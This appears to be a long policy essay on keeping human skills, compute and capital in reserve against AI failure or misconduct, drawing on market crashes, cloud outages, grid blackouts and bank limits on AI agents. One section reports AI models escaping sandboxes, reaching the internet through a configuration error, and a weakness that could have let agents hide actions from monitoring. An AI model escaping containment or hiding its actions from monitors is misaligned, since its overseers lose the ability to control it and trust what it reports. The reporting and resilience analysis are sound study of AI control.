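Some researchers want society to deliberately maintain a stock of skills, as countries do with oil. *Position: Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a Strategic Human Capacity Reserve. It responds to two trends that make each other worse. People lose skill at tasks they delegate to AI (deskilling), and AI develops abilities beyond those of any human expert (supersession). The reserve is meant to provide strategic resilience, a society's ability to keep power over critical systems relative to advanced AI. The paper presents the reserve as a direction for research, with work still needed on threat modelling, skill measurement and policy.

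Threat modelling means working out which failures or conflicts would require people to use their own skills, and which skills they would need. For example, a city would need people who can run pumps during a cloud outage and people who can audit an AI's plans in case it is deceptive. No list of threats will be complete. Bainbridge noted that trainers can't simulate unknown faults and recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems with the information at hand. A crew that has only memorised procedures for known failures may not know how to handle a new one.

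Skill is easier to start measuring. *The generative paradox* (2026) suggests counting the people who can do a task independently and testing how well they recover after automation fails. It also proposes tracking how many people complete training and apprenticeships, so the council could spot a shortage before its older engineers retired. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in already verified work. A test with 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases can distinguish a team that catches half of the errors from one that catches 90%, but it can't detect the skill lost in a single period. The council would need larger or repeated tests to see a slow decline.

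Aviation and nuclear power already have policies for keeping operators in practice. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator was not in a good position to determine how often they did. The rules for reactors are stricter. To stay on active duty, an American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Every operator also takes an annual operating test. Seven 8-hour shifts a quarter are roughly a tenth of a full-time job, so a similar rule for the city's crew need not be very expensive.

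Doing a tenth of tasks without AI may be too little to preserve skills, though. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates people who delegate most of their work to very capable AI and scores their remaining ability. The score rises faster as compulsory practice increases, from 0.159 with none to 0.218 when people do a tenth of tasks without AI, 0.305 at a fifth, and 0.528 at two fifths. The threshold for resilience in the model is 0.5.

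If this is right, the city should concentrate practice in a few people. Suppose 100 workers can spare a combined ten worker-days for practice each day. Nobody comes near 0.5 if they share that time equally, but if 25 of them practise two days in five, those 25 pass it. The calculation assumes each worker's skill develops separately, and the figures come from a simulation, not real workers. A small crew would also be easier to corrupt or lose, so the council would have to weigh that risk against the better practice.

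People can keep in practice without doing all routine work by hand. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes a "strategic human capital reserve", with governments paying for realistic simulators in fields such as cybersecurity, emergency response and infrastructure. It warns that if AI takes over entry-level work, nobody will get the experience they need to become experts. People would then have to rely on AI to check AI, even where both make the same mistakes.

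### Is modest skill worth keeping?

A critic can object that this training prepares people for a world that no longer exists. If AI systems become far better than any engineer and design the grid for each other, a crew with today's skills would be almost useless. Supersession makes this objection hard to dismiss, because people could practise every day and still fall behind.

The critic is largely right about checking an AI's best work. Bainbridge pointed out that companies install a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it decides well. If the computer weighs more factors and works faster than any person can, nobody can check its decisions in real time. People may still be able to judge whether the result is acceptable, for example whether every district has water, but they would miss a subtle flaw in a plan.

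The objection is much weaker when the AI has stopped working, because the crew then only has to meet the residents' basic needs, not match the AI. Suppose the hospitals and water pumps need 8 megawatts. The AI could get the plant's full 20 megawatts, while a cautious crew gets 12. That is 40% less, but still enough for the hospitals and pumps. If lack of practice cut the crew's output to 6 megawatts, the hospitals and pumps would get a quarter less than they need.

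The case for modest skill is therefore fairly strong when the threat is a breakdown, but weak when the threat is an AI system that is still running and working against the crew, because the outcome then depends on people's skill relative to the AI's. *Position* defines resilience in relative terms, which sets a much harder goal than keeping the pumps on.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that people must preserve old skills and also learn to achieve far more with AI. This may be good advice for ordinary work, but it doesn't help a reserve crew if its AI tools fail along with the systems the reserve is supposed to replace. The crew could use AI tools that run on its own computers, as long as it can also do the essential jobs without them.

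How much skill a job needs depends on how complex it is, how quickly people must act, and whether they can safely stop the process while they think. Bainbridge thought that people could learn the basic behaviour of a process on a very primitive simulator, but needed a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. She thought failures that develop within seconds called for reliable automatic equipment. For a city, these distinctions suggest roughly the following division.

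| Task | Time to think | What people would need |
|---|---|---|
| Handing out stored food, fuel and medicine | Days | Paper lists, vehicles and local knowledge |
| Starting a hospital generator or opening a valve | Minutes to hours | A checklist and regular drills |
| Sharing scarce electricity among districts | Hours | Basic training and agreed priorities |
| Reconnecting a grid after a complete shutdown | Hours to plan, seconds to react | Practised specialists and a realistic simulator |
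| Stopping a fault that spreads in seconds | None | Simple automatic protection |
| Finding a hidden flaw in an AI's plan | Varies | Expertise close to the AI's |

Many residents could learn the first three tasks, which would also make the city less dependent on a few keyholders. But the council would have to require hand controls on any pump it buys, and gauges with their own wiring, which Bainbridge recommended for the most important readings.

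Modest skills are also only a temporary solution, because someone must still know how to replace the AI systems. The city would need a few specialists who can do this, with more training than the rest of the crew and a way to keep practising.

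## Deployed systems: failures, manual recovery and spending limits

Automated systems have moved money, computing work and electricity for decades, and some have failed badly enough that regulators or the companies involved published accounts of what happened and what people used to recover. Most of these systems followed fixed rules and were not AI in today's sense, and none ran more than a small part of an economy.

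The public record also overrepresents failures. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, commits to publishing a summary only when a failure has broad and significant effects on customers. Nobody writes a report when software moves traffic away from a broken server and no customer notices. If automation handled 99 faults out of 100, the record would contain only the one it failed to handle. The council can therefore learn from these cases how failures unfold and what helps, but not how often to expect them.

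### Two failures in the stock market

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour, an event traders call the flash crash. The SEC (2010), which regulates American share trading, reported that the S&P 500 index was down 4.35% at 2:40 p.m. and 8.58% a few minutes later.

The official staff report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), attributed the crash largely to one sale on an already nervous day. A fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion in all. The manager's program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 were traded, and 3,600 after a minute in which 40,000 were traded. Fast traders were passing the same contracts back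 and forth, so volume rose even as real buyers left. From 2:32 to 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

The price then fell 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Duffy's (2010) Senate testimony for CME, the exchange where E-Minis trade. A CME safeguard designed to stop such cascades halted trading for five seconds. No person could have made that decision in half a second. Selling pressure eased, some buyers returned, and prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to the official report, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010). The pause broke the feedback between falling prices and more selling, but it didn't correct the fund manager's program, which went on selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market.

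CME Group (2010) concluded that its safeguards had worked as designed. CME had an interest in that verdict, but the SEC's slides also show the rebound starting at the pause. CME had foreseen a cascade in its own market, but the share markets were less prepared. Buyers for many individual shares were disappearing as the futures recovered, and some shares traded for a penny. The circuit breakers for the whole share market required a fall of at least 10%, and a larger one after 2:30 p.m.

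Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from those of moments earlier. People could therefore undo some of the worst financial results, though they could not undo a night without water. Regulators also introduced trading pauses for individual shares and lowered the fall that triggers the first market-wide halt to 7%.

The first explanation of the crash was incomplete. The official report found no market manipulation, but in 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to placing orders he meant to cancel. American prosecutors said his trading had contributed to the crash. A council investigating a failure of its own AI systems might also have to act before it knew the full cause.

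On 1 August 2012, two years after the flash crash, the broker Knight Capital suffered a kind of failure that regulators had already tried to prevent. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, its order router sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes. According to the SEC (2013), Knight had left an unused function in the router and had broken it in 2005 by moving some code. In 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, which set the old function running. The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. Knight lost over $460 million.

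A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 already required brokers to limit their financial exposure before orders reached the market. Knight had some controls, but it had not linked the account where unwanted shares were accumulating to automatic limits on the firm's total exposure. It also did not adequately check the orders leaving the router against those customers had placed. Each order could look ordinary even when the total was ruinous. The SEC criticised Knight for listing its existing controls instead of considering how the router might malfunction.

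Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, a limit that cut off the router after one minute would have saved roughly $450 million, and a person who needed ten minutes to find the switch would have saved about $360 million. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Staff also made the problem worse by removing the new code from seven servers where it was working, according to the SEC's full order.

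Knight survived only because a group of investors put in $400 million within days. Its staff had eventually stopped the router but couldn't recover the money it had lost, so the firm needed capital that the router had never been able to spend. Knight therefore needed both a spending limit to cap its losses and a reserve to cover them.

### Cloud services that people had to repair

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours. Facebook (2021) traced the outage to the system that manages the capacity of its backbone, the tens of thousands of miles of fibre linking its data centres. During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command that was meant to measure spare capacity but disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook had a tool to block dangerous commands, but a bug kept it from blocking this one.

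The servers that direct internet users to Facebook then stopped announcing where they could be reached, because they were programmed to do so whenever they lost their connection to the data centres. This was sensible protection against a fault in one place, but it took the entire company offline when every location lost its connection at once.

Facebook's engineers had a second route into the network for emergencies, but it also failed. APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes* quotes an employee who complained of having "no internal tooling" and said colleagues were standing around. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, which follows the outage from outside the company, also mentions that staff had trouble restoring service.

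Engineers eventually went to the data centres and repaired the network there. Locks and hardened equipment, meant to keep intruders out, slowed them down. They also had to restore services gradually, because a sudden return of demand could have overloaded electrical systems. Facebook said earlier drills had made this stage easier. Those drills had simulated the loss of large parts of its network, but never the whole backbone. BTW Media points out that the main evidence is Facebook's own account, not an independent investigation, though the account includes several embarrassing admissions.

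The city can say that people can operate the plant only if they can get through the gate, open the control cabinet and start the machine when the network is down. An emergency login that uses the same cables as everything else would not be enough.

Four years later, AWS suffered a failure in software it had designed to be highly resilient. The failure began with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book, and AWS used software to keep DynamoDB's entries up to date. A program called the Planner generated plans for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, ran in separate locations and applied the plans, so that the system could keep working if one copy failed.

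AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of the copies interfered with each other. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one, started work and was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The first Enactor's check was now out of date, so it overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted that old plan, although it was in use, which erased every address for DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region. No Enactor could repair the damage. The table below lists the events of the night of 19–20 October 2025 in Pacific time.

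| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | New connections to DynamoDB start to fail |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers find the fault |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes restore internal tools that the engineers need for the repair |
| 2:25 a.m. | All the addresses are back |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers hold back incoming work and begin to restart the system that manages AWS's physical servers |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off an automatic safeguard that is taking healthy equipment out of service |
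| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |

The original fault lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes, and its after-effects lasted almost 12 hours more. The server-management system had fallen so far behind that its tasks expired before it could finish them, and AWS had no established procedure for that situation. The operators' skills mattered most when the engineers had to work one out. A city that restored its AI allocator after a few hours might need its reserve for much longer, while the allocator worked through its backlog.

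AWS had foreseen the loss of any one Enactor, but not this sequence of events. The three Enactors ran independently, but they shared the same flawed logic and acted on the same records, so they were open to a common-mode failure. Keeping a copy of the data in another region was a better backup than a third Enactor, because customers could still reach that copy, although it fell out of date.

AWS then disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. This shows that people can take an automated system out of service, though AWS could manage without these two because it had other systems. It doesn't show that people could have done the automation's daily work. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of address records, and checking just 200,000 of them at a minute each would take over 3,300 hours. If the council's crew is to repair an AI allocator as AWS's engineers repaired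 their automation, it needs access to the allocator's records and software. If the crew has to keep the city going without the allocator, it needs a plant simple enough for people to run.

### How power grids decide the size of a reserve

Electricity grid operators already have a rule for how large a reserve should be, the question the council found hardest. Supply and demand on a grid must match every second. When a big power station suddenly stops, the frequency of the current falls, and if it falls far enough, other stations disconnect to avoid damage. Operators therefore hold enough fast reserve to replace the most power that a single fault could remove. Engineers call this principle N−1, because a grid with N parts must keep working after losing any one of them. Continental Europe plans for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, which is roughly the output of two of its largest nuclear reactors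 and less than 1% of its peak demand.

To apply the rule, grid operators work out what the biggest single loss would be, which they can usually read off a map of the network. They don't need to estimate how often failures happen, the requirement that made the reserve formula in the section on decision theory so hard to use.

Suppose the city divides everything outside its reserve equally among n AI systems and wants to replace any k of them that fail together. Each system directs (1 − R)/n of the total, where R is the reserve's share, so the city needs

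R = k(1 − R)/n, which gives R = k/(n + k).

For the city's 200 megawatts, the rule gives these results:

| AI systems (n) | Systems that fail together (k) | Reserve | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 100 |
| 4 | 1 | 20% | 40 |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 20 |
| 9 | 3 | 25% | 50 |
| 9 | 9 | 50% | 100 |

The one-tenth reserve in the council's motion would be the right size if nine equal AI systems ran the rest and never failed together. If one system ran everything else, or if all nine relied on the same model and failed together, the city would need to reserve half. It could hold less if it were willing to cut off unimportant uses in an emergency, as grid operators plan to do. Under the rule, the council can therefore either hold a larger reserve or limit how much any one AI system controls. The rule doesn't account for the cost of the reserve, so the size it gives may not be the most economical.

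Deciding what counts as a single failure is difficult. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in England. Great Britain's grid operator was holding about 1,000 megawatts of reserve, enough for the largest single loss it expected. But a large offshore wind farm, a gas plant and many small generators all disconnected within a short time, for different technical reasons, and the total loss reached almost 1,900 megawatts. Automatic relays cut off about 1.1 million customers to save the rest of the grid, and local network companies reconnected them within about 45 minutes.

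Some commuter trains took much longer to recover. Their software shut them down when the frequency dropped, and the drivers could not restart about half of the affected trains. A technician had to travel to each of those, even though the electricity was back.

A different kind of failure blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Voltage rose too high, power stations disconnected one after another, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. Investigators for Europe's grid operators had not seen this sequence cause a blackout on the continental grid before. A reserve meant to replace missing power does little against excessive voltage, so even a large enough reserve can be the wrong type.

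Grid operators keep a second kind of protection for when everything else has failed. Most large power stations can't start without outside electricity, because their pumps, fans and controls need it, so operators pay some stations to be able to start alone, which is called black start. A hydroelectric plant may need little more than a battery and water behind a dam, and a gas turbine can start from a diesel generator. Crews then send power down one line to a larger station, add customers in small blocks to keep the frequency steady, and join the restarted areas. In 2025 Spain and Portugal used such plants to restart their grids, and Spain also drew power from France and Morocco. Portugal's grid was back after about 13 hours and Spain's after about 16.

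A black-start plant can be far smaller than the grid it restarts, so a reserve too small to replace the AI-run grid for long could still restart it. In the section on skills, the city's cautious crew had 12 megawatts, of which the hospitals and water pumps needed 8. If a station uses 8% of its output to run its own equipment, the remaining 4 megawatts could start a 50-megawatt station, which could then start the rest. But the crew would have to be able to start those larger stations by hand, which they couldn't do if the stations' controls accepted orders only from the AI system that had failed.

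### AI agents and other people's bank accounts

Banks are limiting AI agents before any comparable failure has occurred. In October 2026, several of the largest American financial firms acknowledged that they restrict agents they do not supply themselves. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) and *Top US Banks Block AI Agents As Bots Access Customer Accounts*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describe their policies.

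| Firm | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Citigroup | No outside agent may log in or make transactions, though some approved services may read account data |
| Bank of America | Limits on agents' access to consumer deposits until it settles who is liable for payments that an AI authorises |
| JPMorgan Chase | No outside agents in client accounts |
| Charles Schwab | No unauthorised agents, of which it reports few |

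The evidence that agents have misbehaved is weaker. Mills (2026) wrote in the Axios report *Scoop* that unvetted agents were getting into American bank accounts. Unnamed people told Axios that some agents had tried to do things their users had apparently not asked for. Some had also contacted call centres. But IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. Morgan Stanley blocks outside agents too, but a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the bank had not seen a rogue one.

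Many of the cases may involve customers who gave an agent their password. The bank then has trouble telling the agent from the customer, and it can't easily call a payment unauthorised when the customer shared the login. In an interview with Scripps News, the security analyst Jake Williams described a rogue agent as one that pursues its task in a way its developer did not anticipate. By that definition, an agent could go rogue while following a well-meaning instruction such as "get me a better return", and make a transfer the customer never wanted.

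Banks also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. According to Albu, they have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more. A customer with $10,000 in an account paying 0.1% would gain $390 a year by moving it to one paying 4%, and the bank would lose a cheap source of funds. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is building its own cash-management tool and that Schwab is introducing its own assistant. Restrictions on outside agents keep some decisions with people but may also steer customers towards the firms' own automation. They could also discourage investment in useful agents, as Zhang and Xu warned.

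Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account. This case-by-case veto can be expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article by a technology executive in The Business Times, cites McKinsey's finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one bank's AI customer-service agent. If oversight costs are proportional to the number of checks, reviewing only the riskiest tenth of actions would cut total variable running costs by about 65%. The executive works for a database company that benefits when banks use more agents, and the figure comes from a single use, but the expense helps explain why firms look for limits that don't need a person to approve each action.

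The broker Robinhood offers such a limit. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes Robinhood's accounts for AI agents, which hold separate funds, cap spending and have a kill switch, while the customer bears the risk. This reverses the council's motion by setting aside a share for the AI and leaving everything else under human direction. A customer who puts $500 of a $10,000 balance into such an account can lose at most 5% of the balance, provided the agent can't borrow or reach the other $9,500. This limit holds without anyone having to predict what the agent might do wrong. The protection weakens as the customer adds money to the account, which many would probably do after a few good months.

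Singapore has the most detailed scheme for checking each action. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), developed with banks and technology firms. Fintech News Singapore says its intended uses include agents that initiate payments, submit trading orders or approve credit. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* explains that SAFR assumes such agents act too fast for people to intervene in practice. SAFR therefore places automatic checkpoints between an agent's decision and its execution. A checkpoint compares the proposed action with what the institution has authorised the agent to do, may call for human review, and keeps a record for later investigation.

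Knight lacked this kind of check between its router and the market. But a checkpoint would have to add up an agent's actions as well as judge each one. An agent that needs approval for any payment above 10,000 euros can still send a million euros without approval by splitting it into 101 smaller payments. The institution also has to foresee which limits matter.

Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what MAS expects from banks, so no institution has to adopt it. A bank that did adopt it would gain a better veto but would not gain a reserve.

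### OpenAI withholds compute from its own models

People can also withhold computing power from a dangerous system, as OpenAI did at least twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

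The second pause lasted 11 days. During that time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its restricted environments by trying to break out, according to its account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. It said the tests had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

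OpenAI could stop because the models it withheld compute from were in training or internal use, and no city's water supply depended on them. In the off-switch model, little was lost by switching off. If OpenAI's models had been running a power grid, an 11-day pause would have used up most of the two weeks' fuel in the council's plant.

The pauses were also voluntary. OpenAI decided when each one began, what it covered and when it was safe to continue, and its competitors had no obligation to stop as well. Proposals to give people outside such companies some control over compute have not been implemented.

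Some outside evidence supports caution about how much the company could see. In October the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The finding does not show that agents used this weakness. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified the repairs.

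OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents. A company can withhold only the compute it controls, so an agent that had copied itself to someone else's machines would keep running during a pause in OpenAI's data centres. The owners of those machines would have to find it and switch it off.

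## Proposals for keeping capital and compute in human hands

OpenAI could pause its models because it controlled the computers they ran on. Most people control no such computers and own few shares. Various proposals would change that by giving citizens capital, giving the public some control over compute, or letting AI systems run companies that people own. Few of these proposals were designed with a human reserve in mind, and most would give people only income or a veto.

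### Cash, funds and shares

Trammell and Ho rank voluntary giving as the scheme that gives citizens the least control. The rich might keep giving if they needed one another's cooperation and refused to deal with anyone who skipped the yearly gift, but a falling-out among them could end the giving. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on voluntary giving.

People could spend a basic income as they like, though the law might stop them from borrowing against future payments, as American law does with Social Security. Free housing and food would leave them less choice, because the state would decide what to provide. A legislature can cut either kind of support, and neither gives people anything they could run themselves.

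In a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns the capital and decides how to use the returns. Norway and Alaska both built one from oil money. Norway's fund was worth about 20 trillion kroner in 2025, or roughly 3.6 million per Norwegian, and owned about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The central bank manages the fund and votes its shares. Parliament decides how much to spend, under a flexible guideline of 3% of the fund's value a year. The government exceeded that guideline in 2020 in response to the pandemic.

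Norway's sovereign wealth fund works as a reserve when Norway is in trouble but the world economy is not. It lost 23% in 2008, during the global financial crisis, though it gained about 26% the next year. If AI systems ran most companies and failed together, the fund's shares would fall just when Norwegians needed the money. Owners can also lose the ability to sell their shares. In February 2022 the government told the fund to sell its Russian shares, worth about 25 billion kroner two months earlier, but market restrictions and sanctions prevented the sale.

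Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its fund's returns. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, which made up most of its roughly $80 billion in 2025, but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that the dividend needs the legislature's approval like any other spending. In 2025 each resident received $1,000, when the old formula would have given them well over $3,000.

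Both funds have lasted for decades, which is encouraging. But their governments still needed citizens' work during that time, so the funds are weaker evidence about an economy in which AI does most of the work.

Citizens would have more control if each of them held shares, and Trammell and Ho suggest that small shareholders might get a veto over some changes in company policy. The main danger is that people would sell. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* says that ordinary Russians received shares in state companies after communism and mostly sold them cheaply, so that a few people gained control within a decade. If a tenth of the remaining holders sold all their shares each year, only 35% would still own any after ten years. Poland put competing investment funds between citizens and companies, and Peterson, Miller and Duettmann report in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that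 27 million Poles received vouchers in these funds. A ban on selling would protect people from selling for too little, but it would also stop them from selling shares to buy fuel in an emergency.

### Taxes on capital and on AI use

These schemes need funding. In 2021 Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, proposed that large American companies give 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, to a fund for all adult citizens. *Contra* and other critiques of lasting inequality favor letting people keep what they receive, but Altman was concerned about tax avoidance. According to *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, he reasoned that companies can manipulate their profits more easily than their shares.

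A tax paid in shares also helps with slow growth, because the fund's holdings grow as fast as the companies do. If the fund received 2.5% of every company each year and nobody sold, it would own 40% of each after 20 years. People would still lose some of their share to AI owners through other channels. If they lost 10% of their share each year but recovered 2.5% of the AI systems' share, they would end up with a fifth of the total, according to the formula in the section on growth models.

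A token tax would fall on the use of AI instead. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write. In 2025, Dario Amodei suggested that the government might take about 3% of the revenue from them. To pay 340 million Americans $1,000 each, as much as Alaska's 2025 dividend, a 3% tax would need over $11 trillion of AI revenue a year, more than a third of American GDP. A company that used its own AI to run its factories would sell no tokens and pay nothing, unless the law also taxed internal use.

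*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) asks how capable AI would have to be to fund a basic income if it took every job and no new ones appeared. It recommends raising the public share of revenue only up to a point, and managing competition between AI firms. Competition lowers prices but leaves less profit to tax. A city that hired several AI suppliers for safety would therefore help shrink the tax base that funds its residents' basic income.

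*AI 2040*, a scenario by the non-profit forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes the most generous payment. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, governments tie each citizen's dividend to the supply of compute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, the dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. This link would keep incomes growing with the AI economy as long as the government honoured it, but Alaska's legislature stopped following the legal formula for its own state's dividend.

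### Claims on space

Taxes meet resistance because they take capital from people who already own it. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann would avoid this by giving people capital that nobody owns yet. They build on Eric Drexler's 1986 idea of an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone then alive would receive an equal, permanent and tradeable claim to the unclaimed resources of space. People born later would depend on gifts and bequests, so nobody could gain a larger share for their family by having more children.

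Owners could trade some of their claims immediately, but a trust would hold most of them and release them gradually, as trusts do for children who inherit young. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to define an equal share, since people may value a nearby asteroid and a distant galaxy very differently.

*AI 2040* contains a similar plan, and its critics mostly argue about whether people should be able to sell their claims. *Contra* expects that tradeable claims would repeat Russia's experience on a larger scale, and that the rich of the 2030s would buy up other people's galaxies. It would ban sales, long leases and the use of claims as collateral, much as American law stops people from signing away their Social Security benefits. It would also leave most of space unallocated so that later generations could correct early mistakes. One reader objected that people might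 copy themselves to gain more in later rounds.

In a discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter doubts that many people would sell their claims, because all the money on Earth could buy out only a small minority of them. But that depends on the price, which would fall if many people sold at once. Russians sold for little because they needed the cash.

The legal basis is missing too. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from appropriating celestial bodies. Under the American-led Artemis Accords, extracting resources is not in itself appropriation, but the Stimson Center, a think tank, finds this hard to reconcile with the treaty and notes that China and Russia have not joined the accords. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a single country or company with a temporary technological lead could seize unowned resources in the solar system before anyone else reached them.

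Even enforceable claims would not give people a reserve under human control. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* quotes *AI 2040*'s supplement on space, which suggests that every probe sent to another star "carry a nightwatchman ASI", an artificial superintelligence that stops settlers from seizing other people's property. Owners would therefore depend on AI systems to reach their property and to protect it. For the foreseeable future, a resident of the city could at most sell their claim.

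### Compute people can use and compute people can stop

People need the power to shut off computers in case an AI system misbehaves, and they need computers they run themselves in case it breaks down. Suppose the city's data centre has 1,000 computers and the council can cut the power to 900 of them. The council can then stop an AI system that is doing harm, but the 900 machines do no work while they are off. If the council runs its own software on the other 100, it can keep ambulance schedules and payroll going, but running those machines doesn't let it stop the rest.

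Shutting down the 900 computers can still free useful electricity. If they draw 27 megawatts, that is more than the council's 20-megawatt plant produces. The hospitals would benefit only if the grid still worked and the crew could direct the power to them.

Publicly owned computers are the most direct way to give people compute they can use. The British government funded Isambard-AI, a computer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced chips, and researchers apply for time on it. The largest company data centres have hundreds of thousands of these chips. A public computer becomes part of a human reserve only if it has its own power, staff and stored copies of its software, and its managers are free to drop routine research in an emergency.

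Publicly owned computers lose value quickly. If chips lose 30% of their value a year, an estimate Trammell and Patel cite, a computer that cost 100 million euros is worth about 17 million after five years. The owner would have to spend 30 million euros in the first year alone to maintain its value. A reserve needs the newest chips if it has to check the work of the newest AI, but older ones are enough to run a payroll.

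Governments could instead require companies to use part of their compute for specific purposes. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that AI companies devote at least 70% to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making their models more capable. The publication requirement is meant to discourage cheating, since a company that secretly used its safety compute to improve its models would have to give the improvement to its competitors. Auditors with access to the company's internal systems would check the figures.

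This plan is designed to slow AI down, and it would leave the company in charge of every machine. The outside customers need not be people, so an AI agent that runs the city's grid could buy its running time out of the 70%. But the AI Futures Project would also let companies meet the safety requirement by donating compute to independent non-profits. If those groups could run their own software without the company's approval, people would have some compute to use, though the machines would still be in the company's building and use its power.

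Companies could get around such rules, for example by paying a customer to produce training data with their models and then buying the data back, so AI Futures Project would ban purchases of AI-generated data. The group would ideally have the government cap the danger each company poses, as judged by independent assessors, since companies would then gain by choosing safer methods. But that system would take longer to prepare, and a government could use the judgments to punish a company it disliked. A percentage applies to every company equally and makes bribery easier to spot.

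Switches would only let people stop compute. A switch could be a breaker on a data centre's power supply, or a chip that stops unless its owner regularly renews a digital licence. With licensed chips, people would not have to act quickly in a crisis, because the chips would stop if nobody renewed the licences. But licensing would add a common-mode failure, since a fault in the licensing system would stop the council's own 100 computers along with the AI's machines if both used the same licences.

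Whoever holds the off switch for a data centre has power over everyone who depends on it. Trammell and Ho's extreme scheme would spread that power by giving each citizen a switch for some of the equipment. If 100,000 residents could each stop an equal part of a city's data centre, the mayor could not shut it down alone. But if only 1% of residents noticed a problem, they could stop only 1% of the machines.

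A treaty would give countries a similar veto over each other. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China take joint control of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. It would take a country more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5%, but arms treaties don't reliably last that long. The United States, for example, left the nuclear deal with Iran after about two years.

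A treaty may also make its own collapse more dangerous. If companies keep building data centres but may not use them to train stronger models, a great deal of spare compute will be available for a race after the collapse. *AI 2040* therefore proposes that each country be able to destroy its extra chips if the treaty ends. People would then lose chips they had held for years, when they might most want a reserve.

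### Companies, owners and signatures

A third group of proposals would leave AI systems in charge of assets but keep people as the legal owners. *How to Count AIs* discusses A-corps, companies in which an AI system would sign contracts and manage the money, while the human owners would receive the profits and could replace the AI, sell their shares or close the company. Since 2021 Wyoming has allowed certain companies that run on blockchain software to leave management to an algorithm, as long as the software can be updated.

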